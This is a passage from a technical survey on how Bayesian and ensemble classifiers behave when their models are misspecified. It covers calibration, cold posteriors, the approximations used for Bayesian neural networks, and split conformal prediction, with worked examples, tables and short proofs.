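which statisticians call the sandwich covariance. The two are equal if the model is correct, because then $V = H$. If a clinic accidentally enters every patient twice, the model treats 100 patients as 200 independent ones. Its intervals are then too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and those meant to have 95 percent coverage have about 83 percent. The error can also go the other way, and *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that posterior intervals may be overconfident or conservative depending on the true distribution.

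Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, produced both errors in one set of simulations. They studied a method that replaces the prior and likelihood with a rule for predicting the next observation from the previous ones. The user simulates many possible continuations of the data and calculates the quantity of interest, such as the mean, from each. The spread of the results serves as the posterior. Frazier and Wang used a rule that draws each new observation from a normal distribution, and recorded how often intervals meant to have 95 percent coverage contained the true value:

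| Data and quantity | Variance in the rule | 100 observations | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data, mean | Matches the data | 92% | 95% | 93.5% |
| Normal data, mean | Too small | 70.5% | 74% | 74.5% |
| Normal data, mean | Too large | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Skewed data, median | Matches the data | 47.5% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Skewed data, 95th percentile | Matches the data | 50.5% | 36% | 10% |

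For the mean of the skewed data, coverage was close to 95 percent even though the model had the wrong shape, because only the mean and variance matter for that estimate. For the median and the 95th percentile, more data made coverage worse because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value. Whether a wrong model is good enough therefore depends on which quantity the user wants to estimate.

Melev and Kauermann made the likelihood wrong by leaving a variable out of their regression. The naive intervals again fell short of 90 percent coverage. Intervals that they had widened using held-out data also fell short when the missing variable had a coefficient of 3. The naive intervals failed because the model assumes a noise variance of 4, but the missing variable adds 9. Even if all the other coefficients were known exactly, 90 percent intervals would have only 64 percent coverage.

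These regression results carry over to classification only in part. A regression model can be right about the average outcome but wrong about the noise around it, whereas a yes-or-no outcome has no separate noise variance because its probability determines its whole distribution. If the same variable were missing from a logistic regression, averaging over its unknown values would flatten the risk curve, much as in MacKay's approximation. With enough data, the fitted model could account for most of this flattening by shrinking its weights by a factor of about 2.1. Its predictions would be less informative but still almost calibrated, provided the missing variable is normally distributed and unrelated to the others. A classifier's likelihood can still be wrong about how risk depends on the inputs, as in the blood marker example, or treat related examples as independent.

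### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen found that a wrong noise assumption can also spoil a regression model's average predictions. Their models had up to 50 features, only four of which mattered, and assumed the same noise everywhere. In the simulated data, about half of the points had every feature and the outcome equal to zero, so they lay exactly on the true line with no noise. The rest were noisier than average. The predictions suffered even though the noiseless points agreed with the right answer.

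Standard Bayesian averaging did badly. The posterior favoured models with too many features, and over the first 100 examples the average squared error was about three times that of the best available model. The predictions were also overconfident, since their squared error was larger than the posterior implied. Averaging eventually recovered, but took longer when the models could have up to 100 features. When the noise really was constant, averaging worked very well with either limit on the number of features.

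This happened because an average of models can behave very differently from any model in it. No single normal curve fits a mixture of noiseless and noisy outcomes well, but an average of several fits better. The posterior therefore gave weight to complex models whose average had a low log loss, even though they predicted the average outcome poorly.

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

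$$p_\eta(\phi \mid D) \propto p(\phi)\, p(D \mid \phi)^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 0.4$, the value chosen in one example, ten observations count as four. SafeBayes tries several powers, predicting each example from the earlier ones, and picks the power for which models drawn from the posterior have the lowest average log loss. This criterion penalises a posterior spread over models that predict well only in combination. SafeBayes did far better than standard averaging on the difficult data and was usually only slightly worse when the model was right. It also helped in some cases where the model was right but the prior favoured coefficients much larger than the true ones.

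This is weaker evidence against Bayesian classifiers than it may seem. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and they consider standard Bayes "just fine" for anyone whose goal is a low log loss. A simple inequality supports them. If $w_i$ is the prior weight of model $i$, then for any data

$$-\log \sum_i w_i\, p(D \mid \phi_i) \;\le\; -\log p(D \mid \phi_{\text{best}}) + \log\frac{1}{w_{\text{best}}},$$

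because the sum on the left includes the best model's own term. The left side is the total log loss of a forecaster who updates after every example. With two equally weighted coin models, this forecaster's total loss exceeds that of the better model by at most 0.69, however long the sequence and however wrong both models are.

Still, the best available model may be poor. Over 1,000 tosses of the 60 percent coin, the 80 percent model's expected loss is about 105 higher than that of the true probability. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.4 doesn't solve this problem. After 30 heads and 20 tails, the odds are 256 to one instead of a million to one, but they keep growing with further tosses. A low log loss doesn't guarantee good answers either. Grünwald and Langford had already proved that in a classification problem with infinitely many models, the posterior can favour bad models forever, although their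 example was quite artificial. In experiments, Bayesian neural networks have often done better with the opposite change, which gives the data more weight.

### The posterior may not be the best average

The two coin models could together predict the 60 percent coin perfectly. Giving the 80 percent model a weight of two thirds and the 20 percent model a weight of one third makes the averaged forecast exactly 60 percent. Bayesian updating moves away from these weights because it rewards models for their individual performance:

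| Weight on the 80% model | Average loss of the separate models | Loss of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| 2/3 | 0.870 | 0.673 |

*Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) shows that this is a general problem. The posterior minimises an upper bound on the average loss of the separate models, but the quality of the prediction depends on the loss of their averaged forecast. The averaged forecast's loss is never higher than the models' average loss, and it can be much lower if the models disagree. In large samples, concentrating on the best single model is optimal only if no average of models predicts better. This condition always holds when one of the models is correct, but it may not hold when none is.

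Masegosa's remedy adds a reward for disagreement among models to the training objective, which keeps the posterior from collapsing onto one model. Masegosa tested it with small neural networks on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The networks either classified the images or predicted their lower halves from their upper halves. The new methods generally had a lower test log loss than standard variational inference or a single network, except in classification on CIFAR-10, where no variational method beat a single network. Masegosa suspects the cause was a poor prior or too simple an approximation of the posterior.

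This diagnosis is almost the reverse of Grünwald and van Ommen's. SafeBayes is designed to make the posterior concentrate on the best single model, whereas Masegosa blames that concentration for poor predictions. They disagree largely because their goals differ. A scientist who wants to know which features matter needs one good model, while someone who only wants accurate class probabilities can use any average of models that predicts well. Masegosa's goal seems more relevant to confidence scores.

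### How far a better model helps

A Bayesian can reply that these are failures of particular models, and that a failed calibration check is a reason to improve the model, much as Dawid recommended. Improving the model works in the simplest examples. The problem with the 60 percent coin disappears if the forecaster allows every chance of heads between 0 and 1, and the blood marker needs only a separate risk for each level. The clinic could learn its prior from the data. The frequencies in its groups vary no more than they would by chance, so a model that estimates the spread of risks would pull every prediction towards 50 percent. But estimating such settings from the data is not always safe, and it failed badly when Grünwald and van Ommen tried it on their regression problem.

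Point estimates also suffer from misspecification. Maximum likelihood converges to the same wrong risks for the blood marker as the posterior does. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, common non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe problems. This part of the reply is right about predictions but less so about error bars, because a frequentist can use the sandwich covariance to get roughly correct intervals for the best parameters of a wrong model, while the standard posterior still has the wrong width.

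Improving the model also requires noticing what is wrong with it. Frazier and Wang tested a common check that simulates new datasets from the model and compares them with the real one. When they applied a normal model to skewed data, a check of the skewness rejected the model in at least 99 percent of datasets, while a check of the variance never did. Someone who checked only the variance would have found no problem, even though the model's intervals for the median almost never contained the true median.

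With a more flexible model, the choice of prior can become a problem again. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, contrast restrictive models, which can become "confidently wrong", with large networks, in which many parameter settings fit the same data. To avoid approximating the posterior, they studied regression networks with one hidden layer, allowed only 200,000 randomly chosen settings of the inner weights, and solved for the last layer exactly. With ten input features, up to 98 percent of these settings still had noticeable posterior weight after training. With more features and about as many examples as hidden units, often only one setting did.

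Fisher and Marzouk then constructed 1,000 settings that fit the training data equally well but gave different predictions for new inputs. As the numbers of examples, hidden units and input features grew in proportion, the predictions did not converge, and their variance increased. This shows that more data need not make the predictions agree if the network grows too. But they built these settings from the training labels, so nobody could have stated a prior over them in advance, and an ordinary prior might behave differently.

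In a classifier, the same kind of disagreement would lower the averaged confidence. If the prior is right, the lower confidence is justified. If the prior gives too much weight to settings that predict badly on new inputs, the classifier will be underconfident. Labelled examples from outside the training set can reveal this, but the training data can't, because all the settings fit it equally well. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, therefore describes Bayesian learning as a best-effort method and relies on conformal prediction for formal guarantees.

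## What experiments with Bayesian networks and ensembles found

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, so an experiment with a Bayesian network tests the prior, the likelihood and the approximation together. The strongest competitor to Bayesian networks has been the deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random initial weights. Many researchers regard deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods, although ensembles may come closer to the posterior average than some methods called Bayesian.

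### Why exact posteriors are out of reach

Computing the posterior density of one setting of the weights, up to a constant, takes one pass through the training data. Averaging over all the settings is much harder, because a million weights with only ten possible values each would have $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ combinations. The posterior also has many separate peaks, partly because swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions.

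Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) have probably come closest to sampling from a neural network's exact posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the network's current weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where valleys are weight settings with high posterior density. The method follows the particle for many small steps, then accepts or rejects the new position in a way that corrects for the steps' errors. If it runs for long enough, it draws samples from the exact posterior.

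Every small step requires a gradient over the whole training set. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, one draw took 70,248 steps. Izmailov and colleagues used 512 specialised processors and kept 720 draws from three separate runs. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data, while ordinary training takes a few hundred.

Even so, the draws may not represent the whole posterior. The three runs agreed well on most predictions, and about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities passed a standard convergence test, but some weights differed greatly between runs.

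### How the approximations work

The Laplace approximation, which Kristiadi and colleagues used, puts a normal distribution around one fitted set of weights. The full covariance matrix for a million weights would have a trillion entries, so practitioners usually keep only its diagonal or treat only the last layer as uncertain. The method misses the posterior's other peaks and can't represent a posterior with an irregular shape.

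Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and variances to bring the product of these distributions as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This takes twice as many parameters as ordinary training, but it leaves out all correlations between weights and usually covers only one peak of the posterior.

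Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout switches off random units in a network at each training step, which discourages overfitting. Most users turn it off for prediction, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times and averages the results. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this can be interpreted as variational inference. However, the spread of the predictions depends on a dropout rate that the user often fixes in advance, so it may not shrink as it should when the network is trained on more data.

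Langevin sampling adds noise to gradient descent. If $U(\phi)$ is minus the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, the simplest version repeats

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - h\,\nabla U(\phi_t) + \sqrt{2hT}\;\xi_t,$$

where $h$ is a small step size, $\xi_t$ is fresh standard normal noise and $T$ is a temperature. With $T=0$ this is gradient descent, which settles at one point. With $T=1$ the weights keep moving, and for small steps they visit each region about as often as the posterior says they should. In practice the sampler estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and skips the accept-or-reject step, and both shortcuts introduce errors. It may also take far too long to travel between peaks.

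A deep ensemble amounts to a posterior that divides all its probability equally among a few trained networks. It reaches several peaks of the true posterior, but doesn't account for the spread around each peak or how much probability each one holds.

Izmailov and colleagues used their own draws as a reference for judging methods that need less computation. The table shows how often each method predicted the same class as the reference on CIFAR-10, and how much probability, on average, would have to move between classes for the two sets of predictions to match. The first row compares one run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the other two.

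| Method | Accuracy | Same answer as reference | Probability to move | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

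The deep ensemble was closer to the reference than mean-field inference was, and about as close as basic Langevin sampling. None of the methods was very close, so poor results from mean-field inference or Langevin sampling don't necessarily mean that the posterior itself performs poorly.

### Mean-field inference can be too uncertain

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, June 2026) showed that mean-field inference can overestimate the uncertainty in predictions even though it underestimates the uncertainty in the weights. It underestimates weight uncertainty, as textbooks warn, because the divergence it minimises heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has little, so the approximation shrinks to fit inside the posterior.

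Suppose a linear model predicts $\phi_1 x_1 + \phi_2 x_2$, and $x_1 = x_2$ in all the training data. The data then pin down the sum of the two weights but provide no information about their difference. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, the inverse of the posterior covariance could be

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For an input of length 1, the exact variance of the prediction is $1/19$, or about 0.05, when $x_1 = x_2$, and 1 when $x_1 = -x_2$. Mean-field inference uses only the diagonal entries, so it gives a variance of $1/10$ in both cases. This is about twice the exact value when $x_1 = x_2$, where inputs resemble the training data, and a tenth of the exact value when $x_1 = -x_2$.

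Odgers and colleagues prove that in linear regression, when all the weights have the same prior variance, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is never smaller than the exact variance. The error can be extreme in high dimensions. If the example had 1,024 weights and inputs of the same length, still all lying along one direction, the mean-field variance would be 0.98, barely below the prior variance, while the exact variance would still be 0.05.

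Too much variance in a classifier's logit pulls the probability towards 50 percent. Mean-field inference could therefore make a classifier underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones. But the proof covers only linear regression. For neural networks, Odgers and colleagues ran a preliminary test on two networks fitted to a wave-shaped curve. The network with 512 units per layer had much wider error bars near the data than the one with 16.

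### The 2019 comparison under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared many of these methods on inputs that drift away from the training data. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them with 16 kinds of image corruption at five strengths each. Under mild corruption, the methods had similarly low calibration errors. Under strong corruption, ensembles of ten networks had the lowest calibration errors and the highest accuracy. Temperature scaling on clean validation images still worked better than no correction, but its calibration error rose sharply as the corruption got stronger. Ensembles and dropout tended to do better.

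An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as one network, which might have explained its advantage. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single networks and the dropout networks. This improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong corruption. They also found that five networks provided most of the benefit of an ensemble, although the results kept improving up to 50.

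The ranking was different on handwritten digits. Variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits, but it had by far the best Brier score once the digits were heavily rotated or moved sideways. Most methods were still very confident when the images showed letters instead of digits.

Ovadia and colleagues used ResNets, which tend to be overconfident, so a method can improve their calibration just by lowering confidence. The result may not hold for networks that are already underconfident, such as ConvNeXt.

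### Better results from a colder posterior

A year later, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported a more troubling result. They used Langevin sampling to draw networks from

$$p_T(\phi \mid D) \propto \bigl[\,p(\phi)\,p(D \mid \phi)\,\bigr]^{1/T}.$$

With $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A "cold" posterior has $T<1$, which concentrates it around the best-fitting settings. With $T=0.1$, every training example counts ten times, and the prior also becomes narrower.

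For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a text network on IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, the average over the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single network with ordinary training. Cooling the posterior made the average better than the single network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log loss were much better at temperatures below 0.1, and the average still beat the single network at 0.0001. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved the Brier score and expected calibration error on CIFAR-10.

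Counting each example ten times has no Bayesian justification if the model is right. Grünwald and van Ommen fixed their misspecified regressions by doing the opposite, giving the data less weight. Wenzel and colleagues found that earlier papers had often cooled their posteriors too, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at a temperature of 1.

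They first suspected that the sampling was inaccurate. On small networks with data simulated from the assumed prior and model, Langevin sampling agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both predicted best at $T=1$, as the theory requires. Diagnostics on the large networks also showed no sign of inaccurate sampling.

The prior seemed a more likely cause. Wenzel and colleagues drew weights at random from it and found that a typical draw assigned almost all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which hardly anyone would expect of a good classifier. But no other prior variance they tried removed the effect. The effect grew with network size, which is consistent with a problem with the prior but doesn't prove one.

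### What the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study found

Izmailov and colleagues got a much better result for the ordinary posterior ($T=1$). Their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo average had higher accuracy and lower log loss than a single network or a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB.

Single networks had the highest calibration errors, and the other methods were about equal. On CIFAR-10, the single network was very overconfident and every other method was underconfident. Deep ensembles and mean-field inference had the best calibration curves, so the method closest to the exact posterior was not the best calibrated. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for exact Bayesian averaging, which covers tasks drawn from the prior rather than a single real dataset.

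The gain in accuracy was also measured against a weaker baseline than usual. Nearly exact Bayesian averaging reached 89.6 percent and a single network 83.4 percent, but Izmailov and colleagues trained every method without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and cropping the training images, because it doesn't fit neatly into a likelihood. With augmentation, the ordinary 20-layer ResNet of Wenzel and colleagues reached 92.2 percent. The two single networks differed in other details and in the amount of data, but augmentation probably accounts for most of the gap between them.

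The average also did badly on corrupted images, where its accuracy fell to that of a single network, about 6 percentage points below the deep ensemble's (last column of the table). One plausible reason is that training on clean images leaves some weights unconstrained, so these keep the full spread of the prior and then affect predictions when images are corrupted. The average was slightly better than the ensemble at giving lower confidence to images from other datasets, such as photos of house numbers.

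### The dispute over cold posteriors

Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Augmentation trains a network on many versions of each photograph, which together carry more information than one version does, but they enter the likelihood as a single example. Lowering the temperature partly corrects this by giving the data more weight.

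This can't explain the result on IMDB, where Wenzel and colleagues used no augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues used the same kind of text network and found that $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log loss, although a colder posterior had a slightly lower calibration error. The two experiments used different samplers and different priors. The prior variance of each weight was 1 in the earlier experiment and 1/40 in the later one. The prior seems the likelier cause of the disagreement, because the earlier sampler did well in its checks. But Izmailov and colleagues' own results barely changed over a wide range of prior variances, so the disagreement remains partly unexplained.

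Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2021 that curated labels cause the cold posterior effect. People who build datasets often keep only the images whose label several annotators agree on. If each of three annotators independently chooses a label with probability $p$, they all choose it with probability $p^3$, and the log loss for their agreement is three times the log loss for one label. A likelihood that treats the agreed label as a single observation therefore gives it too little weight. On this account, the cold posterior again corrects for undercounted evidence.

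Odgers and colleagues identify another cause, which doesn't require the model to be wrong. Mean-field inference exaggerates the variance near the training data, and cooling reduces that variance. In regression tests, temperatures below 1 brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones on familiar inputs, while unfamiliar inputs needed higher temperatures, often above 1. This may help explain why papers on variational inference often weaken the term that ties the approximation to the prior, sometimes by a factor of 100,000. It can't explain what Wenzel and colleagues saw, because they didn't use mean-field inference.

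These explanations are compatible, and more than one is probably right. Most imply that the ordinary posterior is too spread out for the evidence, by an amount that depends on the dataset and method. A user who cools a posterior therefore has to choose the temperature on held-out data, as with temperature scaling, and can no longer claim that the probabilities follow from the prior and likelihood alone.

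### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them underconfident

Ensembles have another source of underconfidence, even when every member is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the answer is A or B with even odds, and two independent signals, each right 80 percent of the time, both point to A. Each signal alone justifies a probability of 80 percent for A, so an ensemble that averages the two also gives 80 percent. But each signal multiplies the odds in favour of A by four, so the combined odds are 16 to one and the correct probability is 94 percent.

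The signals agree 68 percent of the time. When they disagree, the averaged forecast is 50 percent, which is the correct probability. Its mean confidence is 70 percent and its accuracy is 80 percent, although each signal's own forecast is perfectly calibrated.

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that this always happens to some degree. If two or more calibrated forecasts ever differ, no weighted average that uses them all is calibrated. For a yes-or-no outcome the argument is short. Let $Y$ be 1 or 0, let $p_i$ be the forecasts, and let $\bar p$ be their average with weights $w_i$. Calibration of each forecast implies $\mathbb{E}[Y p_i] = \mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$. Taking the weighted average of these equations and subtracting $\mathbb{E}[\bar p^2]$ gives

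$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\bar p)\,\bar p\bigr] = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i-\bar p)^2\bigr].$$

If $\bar p$ were calibrated, the left side would be zero. The right side is the average disagreement between the forecasts, which is positive unless they always coincide. When it is positive, the outcomes rise more steeply than the averaged forecast, so high averaged forecasts tend to be too low and low ones too high. In the example, the actual frequency is 1.47 times as far from 50 percent as the averaged forecast.

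Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, apply a similar argument to neural networks with any number of classes. An ensemble averages its members' predictions, so its confidence can't exceed their average confidence. If the members are calibrated, that average equals their average accuracy. An ensemble is usually more accurate than its average member, and when it is, its confidence is too low. Their experiments on CIFAR-100 also found that combining calibrated networks gives an underconfident ensemble. The effect should be weaker than with the two signals, because networks trained on the same data share many of their mistakes.

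*JUCAL* reports that Rahaman and Thiery (2021) therefore recommend averaging first and calibrating afterwards. This works perfectly in the example with two signals, where a temperature of one half doubles the logit of the averaged forecast, turning 80 percent into 94 and leaving 50 unchanged. An ensemble of overconfident networks can also be well calibrated without any correction, because the underconfidence introduced by averaging partly cancels the networks' overconfidence.

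Exact Bayesian averaging under a correct model avoids the problem because it averages over possible parameter settings, which are individually overconfident, rather than over calibrated forecasters. In the coin factory where every chance of heads is equally common, suppose someone sees three tosses and then draws a single setting from the posterior. If the drawn setting gives heads a 90 percent chance, the next toss is heads only 74 percent of the time. Averaging over all the draws removes exactly this overconfidence. A Bayesian with both signals would update on both pieces of evidence and report 94 percent, rather than average two forecasts.

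Izmailov and colleagues saw signs of such overconfident networks among those they sampled. For some CIFAR-10 images, the sampled networks alternated between giving the true label a probability near 1 and near 0.

### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

A deep ensemble covers several peaks of the posterior but not the spread around each. The Laplace approximation covers the spread around a single peak, so combining the two ought to help. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on two image datasets, a set of film-review sentences and a molecular regression problem. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, then added spread around each network in three ways. The first was a last-layer Laplace approximation, and the second used a flexible transformation to give that approximation a more realistic shape.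 The third, called SWAG, continues training at a constant learning rate and fits a normal distribution to the weights reached along the way. For comparison, they also used the centre of that distribution with no spread.

The table gives each method's average rank by log loss, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst.

| Members | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
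| SWAG centre, no spread | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Laplace with flexible shape | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

A single network improved a lot with the added spread, but with ten or more members the ordinary ensemble ranked first. The ranking by calibration error was similar. Drawing more samples from each network did not change the result, and the weights fitted to the members were almost equal. Narrowing the spread around each member nearly always improved the log loss on the two image datasets. The Bayesian ensembles remained slightly better at recognising unfamiliar data, but their predictions on familiar data were worse.

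Jordahn and colleagues suggest that Wu and Gales's argument may apply, because they had tuned the spread of each network separately on validation data. This tuning is a form of calibration, and calibrated members make an underconfident ensemble. The approximations were also crude, so better ones might still help.

*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that sampling around each peak of the posterior can improve on a deep ensemble, if the sampling is good enough. The method trains a deep ensemble, then starts a fast sampler related to Langevin sampling from each member. On Fashion-MNIST, with a network of about 62,000 parameters, it lowered the log loss from the ensemble's 0.227 to 0.216. On IMDB, it lowered the loss from 0.562 to 0.481 with one text network but made no difference with another. The largest network had about 106,000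 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a lower log loss doesn't by itself establish better calibration.

### Where the classifiers had no data

Real datasets don't come with true probabilities, so Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) generated their own data for *Calibrated and uncertain?*. They drew points in a plane from two classes, using known distributions for the points' distance from the centre, and trained six classifiers on between 250 and 10,000 points. Four used neural networks, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. The other two were a Gaussian process, which puts a prior directly on functions, and a mixture model, which estimates the density of each class across the plane.

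All six methods were fairly well calibrated where data was plentiful. Most training points lay within 30 units of the centre, but Grefsrud and colleagues also tested points 700 to 1,000 units away. At those distances, the neural methods almost always gave the second class a probability close to 100 percent, while the Gaussian process stayed near 50 percent. There was almost no disagreement between ensemble members or between dropout runs.

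Because the formulas are known, the predictions can be checked. In one of the two datasets, the second class does dominate at great distances. In the other, its density falls off faster, and a point 700 units out almost certainly belongs to the first class. The neural methods were just as certain on this dataset, where they were wrong. Averaging can lower confidence only if the ensemble members disagree, and these had all extended the same trend. Some other training settings gave less extreme predictions at great distances, but those networks had learned the training data poorly.

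### Calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty separately

Averaging first and then fitting one temperature corrects an ensemble's confidence overall, but treats aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the outcome) and epistemic uncertainty (here, disagreement between members) alike. *JUCAL* corrects the two separately. With $z_m$ for the logits of member $m$ and $\bar z$ for the members' average logits, its prediction is

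$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar z + c_2\,(z_m - \bar z)}{c_1}\right).$$

The parameter $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature, applied to each member before averaging, and $c_2$ scales the disagreement between members. The method fits both by minimising the log loss of the averaged prediction on held-out data, so it calibrates the ensemble rather than its individual members.

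Suppose two networks give one patient logits of 1 and 5, and both give another a logit of 3. Averaging their predicted probabilities gives risks of 86 and 95 percent. Setting $c_2 = 2$ and leaving $c_1$ at 1 changes the first patient's logits to −1 and 7, which lowers that patient's risk to 63 percent, while the second patient's risk stays at 95 percent. A single temperature applied after averaging could only move both risks towards 50 percent or both away from it.

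The main test in *JUCAL* used fine-tuned language models with 17 to 770 million parameters on six text classification tasks, each with the full training data and again with a tenth of it. For ensembles of 50 models, the two-number correction gave a lower log loss than temperature scaling in all 12 cases. In most of them, five models with the correction did better than 50 with temperature scaling, using about a tenth of the computation per prediction.

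The names "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are less well supported than these results. For the ensembles of 50, the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six tasks when the training data grew tenfold, as it should, while the aleatoric part showed no consistent fall. But the log loss depends only on the averaged probability, so a good fit can't confirm that the split between the two is right. Also, because the held-out data resemble the training data, a value of $c_2$ that suits them may be wrong for inputs far from the training data. If all the members agree on those inputs, as in Grefsrud and colleagues' experiment, changing $c_2$ has no effect.

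## Prediction sets, coverage and set size

A classifier can also express uncertainty by listing several labels instead of choosing one. Such a list is called a prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who learns that a patient has disease B or disease D, and so knows which further tests to order.

Cohen and colleagues judge prediction sets by coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, and inefficiency, the average number of labels in the set. Neither measure is enough alone. In the example with four radio channels, a device that always lists all four has 100 percent coverage, but its sets are useless. A device that always returns the empty set has zero inefficiency, the lowest possible, but never includes the right channel. Researchers therefore fix a target for coverage, often 90 percent, and look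 for the smallest sets that reach it.

### The naive set

A naive set lists the most probable labels until their reported probabilities total at least 90 percent. If a classifier gives four labels probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the first two total only 0.85, so the set also includes the third, which raises the total to 0.95. If the probabilities are right, the set's coverage is therefore 95 percent. Coverage exceeds 90 percent because the third label is either in the set or not. Including that label only half of the time would lower coverage to exactly 90 percent.

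Suppose an overconfident classifier assigns four labels probabilities of 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The naive set contains only the first label. If that label is correct in 75 percent of such cases, coverage for them is 75 percent instead of the intended 90 percent.

Confidence calibration does not prevent this kind of failure. Suppose a classifier always reports probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and the true label is its first choice 55 percent of the time and its last choice 45 percent of the time. Its confidence is calibrated, but the naive set of its top three labels, whose probabilities total 0.95, contains the true label only 55 percent of the time. Calibration of the whole probability vector would prevent the failure, because each set would then contain the true label at least as often as its total probability implies, but this kind of calibration is hard to check.

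### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces trust in the probabilities with a comparison on held-out data. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit the classifier on one part of the data.
2. Give each case in the held-out part a score that is high when the classifier did badly on the true label. One choice is $s(x,y) = 1 - p(y \mid x)$, one minus the probability of that label.
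3. Sort the $n$ held-out scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses.
4. For a new input, list every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 19 held-out cases and a 10 percent miss rate, $k = 0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.97, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.03. The overconfident prediction of 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 gives a set of two labels instead of one.

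The proof that this reaches 90 percent coverage is short. It assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this. Take the 19 held-out scores together with the score of the new case's true label, and suppose that there are no ties. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no higher than the 18th smallest of the other 19, which means that its rank is 18 or lower. The probability of this is $18/20$, or 90 percent. In general, without ties,

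$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\text{set contains } y) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Ties can only raise coverage. With a 90 percent target and fewer than nine held-out cases, $k$ is larger than $n$, so the prediction set must include every label.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the classifier. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, note that even random scores give valid sets. With four labels, though, these sets would include each label about 90 percent of the time and contain 3.6 labels on average. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, therefore call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

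The 90 percent coverage is an average over possible held-out samples as well as over new cases. A user who draws one sample of 19 and keeps the resulting threshold may get lower coverage, because coverage varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 1,000 held-out cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

### Experiments with radio signals

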